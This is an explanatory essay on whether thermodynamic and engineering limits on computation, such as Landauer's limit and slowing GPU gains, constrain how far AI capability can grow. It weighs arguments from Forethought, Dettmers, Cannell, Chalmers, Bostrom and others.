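# Do Distant Physical Limits on Computation Constrain Intelligence?

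## The physical limits on computation and how far away they are

The laws of physics limit how much any machine can compute with a given amount of energy, matter, space and time. These limits follow mostly from thermodynamics and quantum mechanics, and present computers are far below them, by more than six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in energy efficiency and by vastly more in speed per kilogram. The limits matter to debates about artificial intelligence because AI systems have improved in large part by using more computation. If more computation continues to produce more intelligence, the distance to the limits might indicate how far machine intelligence can go. But that distance might not matter if money, data or good ideas run out long before computers approach the limits.

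The usual unit of AI computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. "Compute" means the number of FLOPs used to train or run a system.

### The Landauer limit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it discards information. His argument starts with a very simple memory, a particle that sits in one of two dips separated by a hump. One dip stands for 0 and the other for 1. The command "restore to 1" must leave the particle in the second dip wherever it began. Someone who knows where the particle is can do this without any net use of energy, by pushing it over the hump if necessary and recovering the energy on the way down. But a computer applies the same push whatever the data are, and no single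 push can work for both starting positions without friction. This is because the laws of mechanics also hold in reverse. If a frictionless process brought both starting positions to the same end, the reversed process would lead from one position to two different ends, which is impossible under deterministic laws. The process therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, states the principle in terms of entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic states a system might be in. Erasing a bit (one 0 or 1) halves the number of states open to the memory. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to take up at least as much as the memory loses. For one bit that is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.693, and at absolute temperature T the heat comes to

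E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At this limit, one joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, is enough to erase between 3 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10²⁰ bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses the same figure as a benchmark for how efficiently a machine could learn.

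Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts bit erasures into arithmetic operations by counting the bits each operation erases. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases 8, plus a few more in intermediate steps. Forethought rounds this to 10 erasures per operation, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Its figure for chips in early 2025 is about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is below the ceiling by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

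Ten erasures is a generous assumption, because a multiplier built from ordinary logic gates discards bits at many points inside the circuit. If the real count were a thousand, the ceiling would drop to 3 × 10¹⁷ and the gap to 4.5 orders of magnitude, which is still a factor of about thirty thousand.

The figure for existing chips holds up against the hardware of 2026. NVIDIA lists 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision and 1.4 × 10²¹ at 4-bit for a 100-megawatt data centre filled with its Vera Rubin systems. A hundred megawatts is 10⁸ joules per second, so these come to 7 × 10¹² and 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes an AI chip that performs over 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit and over 10¹⁶ at 4-bit within 750 watts, which gives nearly the same efficiency. These are peak rates from the sellers' specifications, and the hardware runs real workloads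 at lower rates. Moving to 4-bit arithmetic does not bring chips any closer to the limit, because an operation on numbers half as long also erases about half as many bits, so the maximum possible number of operations per joule roughly doubles too.

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of the leading AI chips has historically doubled every two years. At that pace, closing the gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take a little over forty years. Thermodynamics is not what holds chips back in the meantime. Takahashi and Hayashi point out that extra training energy already yields less and less improvement in language models, which they attribute to the algorithms and to engineering losses such as idle hardware, cooling, and moving data in and out of memory.

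### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. Landauer saw that a machine could avoid erasure by keeping every intermediate result, but thought such a machine would fill up with leftover data and be of no practical use. In 1973 Bennett showed that a program can run entirely in steps that have a unique inverse, provided it keeps a copy of its input. It can then clear the leftover data by running those steps in reverse instead of erasing it. Bennett holds that this need not take much more time or memory than the ordinary version of the program.

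This approach, called reversible computing, could in principle get past the Landauer limit. But in the designs that work amid ordinary thermal noise, the heat per step approaches zero only as the machine runs more and more slowly. The machine also needs blank memory to write on, and Takahashi and Hayashi show that the apparent efficiency can be made arbitrarily large by ignoring the energy needed to prepare that memory. Real machines also make errors, and erasing an erroneous bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, like any other erasure. Forethought mentions reversible computing as a reason the true ceiling may be higher than its estimate, but doesn't say how much higher.

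### Limits on speed, storage and distance

Physics limits the speed of computation as well as its energy efficiency. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system with a given energy to change from one distinguishable state to another. Since mass is a form of energy, a kilogram of anything can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits per second, which is called the Bremermann limit. Critics have found fault with Bremermann's derivation, but Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, uses a different method to derive a similar limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram.

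The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of space can hold, given its size and the energy inside it. For one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre, the limit is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's thermodynamic estimate for the same system is much lower, at about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

Finally, the speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can exchange results. A signal needs at least a microsecond to cross a 300-metre data centre. A processor completes thousands of cycles in that time, so a very large computer has to do most of its work in parallel.

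These limits are of little use for judging machines that anyone might build. To reach the limit on speed, a computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares the inside of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Just removing its errors would mean taking in and giving off some 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the sun. By the same reckoning, a kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could still manage around 10⁴⁰ operations per second. A computer made of known materials would have trouble getting its heat out long before it reached that speed, so estimates of the room left for AI usually start from Landauer's limit.

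### How much room is left

A quantity's headroom is how much it can grow before it reaches a limit. Forethought measures AI's headroom in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, a method that reaches the same result with half the operations counts as twice the compute. This puts software and hardware on one scale, so their headrooms can be added when measured in orders of magnitude.

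| Source of growth | Headroom (orders of magnitude) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | about 6 | 18 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| More chips, with all the sun's output (in place of the row above) | about 14 | 32 |

Forethought calls the work a "rough research note" and says it is less confident in its methods than usual. The software figure is the least certain. It is the middle of a range from 9 to 15, which is based on a comparison between AI training and human learning. The figure in the chip row comes from the Landauer calculation above, rounded down from 6.5.

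The production row uses the amount of energy AI chips could use as a measure of how many could run. Forethought estimates that they used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity in early 2025. That share might grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth might then raise humanity's whole energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy used by AI chips by 300,000, which is 5.5 orders of magnitude, again rounded down. Capturing everything the sun emits would multiply it by a further billion. Any growth in AI's share of electricity since early 2025 has already used up some of the hundredfold increase.

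How long it would take to use up 23 orders of magnitude depends on how fast compute grows. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that effective compute has recently grown by roughly one order of magnitude a year. This estimate multiplies three yearly factors, which are 1.5 for the compute that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for better algorithms. At a threefold gain each year, software would use up its 12 orders of magnitude in about 25 years. If energy use grew in step with spending, the production row would be used up in about 14 years. The first hundredfold increase, which would bring AI's use to between a tenth and a third of present electricity, would take only five. We shouldn't expect these trends to continue for that long, but the calculation suggests that growth in the number of chips will meet some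 obstacle well before chip efficiency gets near Landauer's limit, and that the obstacle need not be a law of physics.

A physical limit, such as Landauer's, holds for every technology, while a paradigm limit holds for one kind of technology and a different kind might pass it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the paradigm limit for CMOS, the standard way of making silicon chips, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. That is about 300 times the efficiency of 2026 hardware, but still thousands of times below the Landauer limit.

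A binding constraint is the input whose shortage stops progress, however plentiful the others are. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, observed that the company was selling its new system on AI output per megawatt, as though electricity and not silicon were the scarce resource. That is a reading of a sales pitch, but it illustrates the point. A data centre that cannot get enough power is short of power stations and grid connections. It would be just as short of them if the Landauer limit did not exist, though more efficient chips would help.

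### From energy to results

Whether the distant limits constrain intelligence depends on a chain of steps. Chips use energy to perform operations. The number of operations and the quality of the algorithms together determine effective compute. Effective compute produces capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks, and capability produces results in the world, such as a new drug or a victory in war. Physics sets a firm limit only on the first step. The later steps depend on other kinds of facts, and there are four main views about where in the chain the problem lies.

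People who think usable hardware is already close to its limits dispute the link from energy to operations. They accept the Landauer calculation but doubt that any machine people can manufacture will come near that limit, so they put the practical headroom in the chip row at perhaps two orders of magnitude instead of six.

On one view, money, chips and human institutions become limiting before physics does. Somebody has to pay for the power stations and factories, and Forethought explicitly sets such human constraints aside. Even a capable system has to act through laboratories, firms and governments that work at their own pace. Genewein and colleagues list a related limit on any superintelligence, the time it takes to build things and to run experiments that no simulation can replace.

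Those who think the limits still set ceilings that matter doubt that more effective compute will bring much more capability. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same fixed amount of capability, 23 orders of magnitude of headroom provide only 23 equal steps. If capability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, the same headroom would multiply it by 10²³. Genewein and colleagues think no definitive answer is possible about which of these the future will resemble, and they allow for anything in between.

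Those who consider the limits too distant to matter argue that growth in compute could have dramatic effects without coming anywhere near them. If the capability that would decide a war or transform an economy needs only a few more orders of magnitude of effective compute, it makes no difference whether physics would have allowed 18 or 32.

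## The view that the limits are too distant to matter

People who consider the physical limits too distant to matter usually start from the human brain. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human brains are far from what physics allows.
2. Machines can therefore exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.
3. The capability that would decide the future lies inside that margin.
4. The limits therefore offer no reassurance about AI, and plans should not depend on them.

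No missile can travel faster than light, but missiles do their damage at a tiny fraction of that speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think the physical limits on intelligence are similarly far above the level at which it becomes dangerous. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that machines could get near the physical limits in every respect in which brains fall short of them. They add that being far ahead in just one or two respects might be enough for a decisive advantage.

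### How the argument developed

The idea of a wide margin goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. In the resulting "intelligence explosion", Good wrote, "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good explained how machines might get far ahead of humans, but he assumed that there is room for them to do so.

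In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics must limit the growth of machine intelligence somewhere, but thinks it unlikely that "human processing is even close to the limits of what is physically possible". Machines might therefore far surpass us before they reach those limits. Chalmers counts a machine as superintelligent only if it is at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

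Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) adds a detailed comparison of brains with digital hardware. In a passage that AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom concludes that the ultimate limits of hardware are "vastly higher than those of biological computing substrates". Bostrom's explanation for why humans would be so far below those limits is that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we hold that place because we got there first. Civilisation develops much faster than species evolve, so the first species clever enough to start one will be building computers before evolution can make it much cleverer. On this account, human intelligence is close to the minimum that civilisation requires, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were also close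 to the maximum that physics allows.

### Why brains might be far from the limits

Speed is the easiest reason to quantify. Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 signals a second and that of a microprocessor at about two billion cycles a second, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. Because neurons are so slow, anything a brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps.

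One tick of a processor does less than one signal from a neuron, so comparing their raw speeds exaggerates the machine's advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares try to correct for this by assuming that a neuron sends at most 100 signals a second and that a machine needs a thousand transistor switches, one after another, to do the work of each signal. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million signals a second, which is still 10,000 times faster than the neuron. They offer this as a rough lower bound on what is physically possible, not as an estimate of what it takes to simulate a neuron.

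The calculation counts only the steps that must happen one after another. A machine that did everything a brain does, 10,000 times faster, would also perform 10,000 times as many operations each second. If it were as energy-efficient as the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, it would need about 200 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt data centre could power about 500 such machines.

Brains also face limits on size. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, a constraint that Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* describes as an accident of evolution, and the body has to feed the brain. Slow nerve signals are another problem for large brains. They travel at no more than 120 metres a second, so two parts of a brain that must exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds can be at most 60 centimetres apart. At the speed of light, they could be 1,500 kilometres apart. According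 to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. The article suggests that physics may prevent the human brain from evolving into a much more powerful one. That would be a paradigm limit, which applies only to thinking machines made of neurons.

Yudkowsky thinks that brains waste energy because they have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can fire again. He also argues that evolution has had little time to make large brains efficient, because they are recent. The enzyme that makes the cell's fuel may be almost perfectly efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Jacob Cannell quotes this reasoning in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and rejects the conclusion that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from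 the thermodynamic limit.

The last reason is copying. A human child takes many years to raise and starts out knowing nothing that its parents learned. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a finished program, and Bostrom imagines a billion copies that pool everything they learned in the previous hour. This advantage doesn't depend on how efficient brains are. Even if Cannell is right about energy, machines could still be faster, larger and far more numerous than people.

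### Whether more thinking means better thinking

Most of these reasons concern the quantity of thought. Showing that machines could exceed human intelligence by a wide margin may also require showing that they could think better, and the evidence for that is thinner. Bostrom points out that the changes in brain volume and wiring that separate humans from other apes were minor but had enormous consequences. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzees'. But sperm whales have brains five times the size of ours, so volume alone can't explain the difference, and nobody knows how many improvements in wiring remain to be found.

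Chalmers answers that the space of possible computations is vast, and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the best of them. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to critics, he adds that quantity might be enough. In his example, a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be many levels beyond us, even if none of its individual thoughts were better than a genius's.

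The example is more extreme than it needs to be. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so even with hundreds of copies working in parallel, the being would have to think far more than 10,000 times faster than a person. At 10,000 times human speed, five years of thought would take a little over four hours. But the Manhattan Project also required building reactors and producing plutonium, and faster thinking would not have sped up those jobs nearly as much.

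The physical case for a wide margin is therefore strong where speed and numbers matter. Where the quality of ideas matters, the case rests mainly on the argument that evolution is unlikely to have stopped near the upper limit. I think that is a good reason to expect some room above us, but we can't tell from it how much.

### Whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, doubts that there is any room between human intelligence and the limit. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he objects that believers in superintelligence assume without evidence that intelligence can grow forever. He argues that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to be finite, so intelligence probably is too. He then asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

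Kelly is right that intelligence has an upper limit, if it depends on computation at all. But the argument for ignoring the limits doesn't require intelligence to be infinite, and Chalmers denies that it could be. The ceiling might be just above the cleverest human or a million times higher, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it exists. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, says that we don't know how smart a mind can be, but that we can still be confident that machines can be much smarter than anything biological.

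Facts about brains provide some evidence that humans are not at the limit of intelligence. Evolution had to work with slow neurons, scarce food and narrow birth canals. If humans were at the maximum, it would have achieved the best result that any process could, despite those constraints. Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument against this possibility, but anyone who believes it would need to explain why no possible mind could exceed the human limit.

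Kelly's better objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, and a calculator is better than any of us at arithmetic, but neither is generally more intelligent than a human. Kelly adds that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be best at everything. If Kelly is right, it is unclear what exceeding human intelligence "by a wide margin" would mean.

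Chalmers had already restated the argument to avoid the problem. His version replaces general intelligence with one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and another that we care about, such as doing science or making weapons. The argument holds if enough growth in the first produces growth in the second. Chalmers says it is an open question whether it does, but the question concerns particular abilities and does not require a single scale. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write, in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, that what matters is whether machines can predict and steer the world.

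Trade-offs are also less severe for machines. A brain has a fixed supply of energy and space, so tissue devoted to one skill is not available for another. The owner of a data centre can run a system for chemistry next to a system for military planning, and buy more hardware if both need it. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay replying to Kelly, similarly argues that the trade-offs constraining human cognition do not limit artificial superintelligence.

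Some tasks do have low ceilings, however. Heninger and Johnson give the example of weather in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Small measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system like the atmosphere, so each tenfold improvement in the initial measurements extends the forecast by only the same fixed amount of time. After about ten days, a detailed forecast is worse than a guess based on the historical climate. Since quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurements, no amount of intelligence would predict the weather a year ahead. One reader replied that people handle weather mostly by preparing for whatever comes, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where it is easier to control. A low ceiling on prediction need not mean a low ceiling on getting what one wants. But how far machines can exceed us will differ from task to task, and for some tasks the margin will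 be small.

### Why distance from the limit is not enough

Even if brains are far from the physical limits and machines can go well beyond brains, it doesn't follow that machines will get that far, or that getting there would let them decide the future. We know that missiles are dangerous well below the speed of light because we have seen what they do, but we haven't seen what intelligence above the human level does.

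Chalmers's own treatment of diminishing returns illustrates the difficulty. Good's explosion depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But suppose the first gain is 10 per cent, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on. The total is then

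1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

and the process stalls about 21 per cent above where it started. The physical limit could be a thousand times higher or 10²³ times higher, and the result would be the same.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott pressed this objection against Chalmers, who replied that the argument stipulates a minimum gain at each step. That answers the logical objection but leaves open whether real systems would achieve the minimum. Chalmers thinks they might, because small differences in ability among humans already produce large differences in results. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. This is suggestive, but nobody has measured the difference in ability between Turing and an average person, and Turing could build on the work of other logicians. Chalmers concedes that the prospects for an intelligence explosion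 may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also treats the returns on reinvesting intelligence as the key issue.

Even optimists about AI can expect poor returns on computation. Kelly asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level AI by 2029, for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil answered that it improves by levels, and that each additional level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. If so, even growing computation by many orders of magnitude would yield a modest number of levels. That might still be plenty if being one or two levels above humans were enough to win a war.

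So a great deal depends on how large a lead in capability is needed to be decisive. Yudkowsky and Soares think a very small lead is enough, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, who prevailed with the same kind of brains as the people they conquered. If they are right, the future could be decided just above the human level, however high the physical limit is. If they are wrong and the lead would have to be enormous, the outcome depends mainly on how efficiently operations turn into capability, and not much on how distant the limit is.

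The final step, that plans should not depend on the limits, also goes a little too far. Limits too high to prevent a dangerous machine might still affect how quickly one arrives. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell reasons that if brains are six orders of magnitude from the practical limits on energy efficiency, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after machines match brains, or for much less time if AI speeds up the work. If brains are already near those limits, hardware would have little room left to improve once machines caught up, and any takeoff would be slower. Which of these is true affects how long people preparing for advanced AI would have to respond.

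## The view that usable hardware is already close to its limits

Chips could become millions of times more efficient before reaching the Landauer limit, but Tim Dettmers thinks the chips people can build have almost stopped improving. Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that let AI models run on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he criticizes people who expect superintelligence for treating computation as abstract and forgetting that it is physical.

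Dettmers assumes that steady gains in AI need exponentially growing compute. For years GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI, also improved exponentially, so steady gains cost roughly steady amounts of money. But he thinks that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since added features that can each improve performance only once. With those used up, every further gain costs exponentially more. In December 2025 he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

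Dettmers also doesn't expect a superintelligence to find a way around these limits. He considers the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, close to physically optimal, and thinks the problem of serving models to users efficiently is largely solved. He still sees AI as a useful tool, and wrote a month later that AI agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text.

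### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A processor does arithmetic in small circuits and has to fetch their data from memory. It keeps the data it needs soonest in memories called caches. The L1 cache sits beside the arithmetic circuits, and the larger L2 and L3 caches are further away. Dettmers points out that all three use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel.

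Dettmers says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay in a plain wire, because the wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length. The energy grows only in proportion to length, but is still large compared with the energy of arithmetic. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that moving one bit one millimetre takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, and that a large GPU's separate memory chips are about three centimetres away. Fetching an 8-bit number from them would then take about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. At the peak rates that NVIDIA lists for its 2026 systems, one 8-bit operation takes about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so fetching the number uses as much energy as about 170 operations.

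Smaller transistors make the imbalance worse. If a manufacturer halves the length and width of every feature on a chip, four times as many transistors fit in the same area. But the connections to outside memory run through the chip's edge, where only twice as many wires fit, so each transistor gets half as much data. Dettmers writes that a company could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough. Memory already takes up most of the area of a modern chip.

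The usual remedy is to use each number many times before fetching the next. A system in training processes many pieces of text together, so it uses each of the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned) many times per fetch. A system writing an answer for a single user must fetch nearly all the active parameters again for every word, and uses each about once per fetch. Serving hundreds of users together solves much of the problem, which is why Dettmers says large models run efficiently only for companies with many users.

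### Features that work only once

Dettmers lists the main improvements to GPUs in recent years. Manufacturers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, then added circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. They placed faster memory next to the processor and added hardware that moves blocks of data without occupying the processor. Finally, they moved to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers.

Shorter numbers mean fewer bits to move and allow smaller multiplying circuits. But numbers can't keep getting shorter for long, since halving the length of a 4-bit number twice leaves a single bit. Each halving also reduces how many values a number can take, from 65,536 at 16 bits to 256 at 8 bits and only 16 at 4 bits.

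So far the loss of accuracy has been small. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* finds that the language model DeepSeek-R1 scores within about 1 per cent of its 8-bit results on most tests of reasoning and knowledge when it uses the company's 4-bit format. Training also runs 1.9 times faster than with 8-bit numbers, and peak output when answering users triples. But a rival 4-bit format needed 36 per cent more training text to reach the same error, so how a format represents numbers matters a good deal at 4 bits. Dettmers concludes from his research on number formats that reducing precision further will require trading memory against speed.

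The argument is convincing for precision, where we can count the remaining steps. It is weaker for hardware in general. Half a dozen unrepeatable improvements in less than a decade still add up to rapid progress, and many technologies advance through a long run of such improvements. Dettmers would need to show that engineers won't find another one. He names better memory and better ways of packaging several chips together as the remaining candidates, and expects little from either.

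### Idle chips and models that lag behind

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers within a week. His main point, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), is that existing chips spend most of their time idle. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could perform. When models answer users, the figure is often below 10 per cent.

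Perfect software could thus speed up training fivefold. Combined with NVIDIA's 1.9-fold gain from 4-bit training, the total speedup would be 9.5-fold, or about one order of magnitude. The practical gain would be smaller, because real software never keeps every circuit busy. This improvement, too, would work only once, because nobody can use more than 100 per cent of a chip.

Low utilisation is partly the problem Dettmers describes, since chips sit idle largely because they are waiting for data. Fu and Dettmers disagree about how much of the lost time better software can recover. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that engineers increased the output of an AMD chip running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro by a factor of 110.5 in 26 days through software changes alone. But the first version produced only 20 tokens (pieces of words) a second per chip. Most of the factor probably reflects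 how poor that version was, and a mature system would have much less to gain.

Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware, because the models that people judged in late 2025 were trained on older chips and developers had not yet trained on the newest clusters of more than 100,000 chips. If so, models would keep improving for a while even if chips stopped improving. Nesov makes a similar argument about model size in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*. He expected Google's new chips to make it possible to serve models with tens of trillions of parameters by around the end of 2026, ten times larger than those in use when he wrote.

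The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a chip is used. That would help developers recover wasted capacity faster, but it wouldn't raise the chip's maximum capacity.

### How much room silicon has left

Dettmers doesn't calculate how close silicon is to its limit. Ho and colleagues do, for energy. Their estimate for CMOS chips adds up three ways in which a chip uses energy:

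- **Switching.** Turning a transistor on or off takes a minimum amount of energy, which they derive from Landauer's principle.
- **Wires.** Sending a signal means charging a wire, and the energy depends on the wire's capacitance.
- **Leakage.** Some current trickles through transistors even when they are off.

Ho and colleagues work out the energy per operation for each of these, using physical theory, earlier estimates and data from existing chips. From these figures they derive a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which they estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

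Dividing the limit by 200 gives about 2.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule for 2023. That is more than the 1.4 × 10¹³ that NVIDIA's listing implies for 2026, even though efficiency hasn't fallen. Leading AI chips in 2023 had no 4-bit floating-point mode, so the 2023 figure must be converted from operations on longer numbers.

At the historical pace of 40 per cent a year reported by Epoch AI, room for a 200-fold improvement would last about 16 years, and room for a 50-fold improvement would last nearly 12. So physics doesn't explain why GPUs should stop improving in 2026 or 2027. But this estimate concerns energy, and Dettmers's argument is mostly about the supply of data and the cost of hardware. A chip could come close to the energy limit and still sit idle much of the time while it waits for data from memory.

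### The forecasts a year later

By December 2026, one year of Dettmers's one-to-two-year forecast had passed. His claim that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully can already be tested, at least for energy efficiency. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's H100 chip from 2022 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The 2026 systems perform ten times as many, but on 4-bit numbers. If each halving of the number length doubles the rate, shorter numbers account for a factor of four and everything else for a factor of 2.5.

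At 40 per cent a year, four years should have brought a 3.8-fold improvement. Dettmers is therefore right that much of the recent progress comes from using shorter numbers. Other improvements seem to have slowed, but they haven't stopped.

Dettmers's claim about cost looks worse. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys has recently grown by a factor of 1.5 a year. At that rate, a dollar would have bought about 17 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2018. Some of the increase may come from the features that Dettmers calls one-offs, but buyers still got more compute for their money.

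Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini model of late 2025 might signal a plateau in AI progress, but models improved rapidly throughout 2026. This doesn't refute his view of chips, because better algorithms, larger clusters and the lag that Fu described could all explain progress even if hardware was barely improving. It does show that a slowdown in chips, if there is one, doesn't quickly slow AI progress. The claim that scaling will become physically infeasible by the end of 2027 is still open.

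### Whether the brain is already at the limit

Dettmers believes that human brains have reached a physical limit too. He argues that a larger brain would need more energy, and that a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply both her own brain and her child's. That limit would apply to primates, not computers. Cannell makes the more general claim that the brain is already about as energy-efficient as any conventional computer can be. If he is right, chips won't become much more energy-efficient than the brain.

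The Landauer minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, applies only to a switch that is infinitely slow or wrong half the time. Cannell argues that a reliable switch needs about one electronvolt, some 50 times more. He then treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must use that much energy to pass on a bit. This gives 10⁻¹³ joules per bit per millimetre, close to what real wires use.

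The same method gives a minimum of about one watt for the brain's wiring. Cannell estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, the junctions between neurons, assuming each performs something like an 8-bit multiplication using about 100,000 charged particles. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, which is within roughly one order of magnitude of the minimum. By similar reasoning, he estimates that the GPUs of 2021 were one or two orders of magnitude from their own minimum.

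Physicists and engineers objected most strongly to the treatment of wires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes argues that no law sets a minimum energy for moving a bit. A wire could carry a signal reliably at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use about 500 millivolts because transistors need that much to switch, and designers run the wires at the same voltage. Since the energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, the wires lose (500 ÷ 0.7)², or about half a million, times as much energy as necessary. Avoiding this waste would require either billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch. Byrnes thinks both are physically possible but doesn't expect either soon.

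Another critic, who goes by spxtr, found a counterexample in an existing product. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had offered a prize for checking Cannell's claims, reproduces it in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. A 100-metre coaxial cable that takes in one watt at 5 gigahertz loses 0.906 watts as heat and could carry about 160 billion bits a second. It therefore loses less than 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell's lowest figure for a wire is 10⁻¹⁴. The cable is far too thick to fit inside a chip, but if Cannell's figure were a law of physics, it would apply to the cable too.

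A third critic, DaemonicSigil, disputed the other steps in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A computer can store a bit with plenty of energy for reliability and recover most of that energy when erasing the bit, so only the Landauer minimum has to become heat. A computer also doesn't have to multiply the way a synapse does. Cannell's method implies about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication, while DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication at less than 0.32 electronvolts.

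Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, said that physicists in the field regard reversible computing as a non-starter, which gives some support for setting the alternatives aside. He also presumes that evolution has heavily optimised the brain's energy use, because brains use so much energy. But the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is close to Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). Both could be right, since a brain can be the best that evolution could build from cells and still be far from what physics allows.

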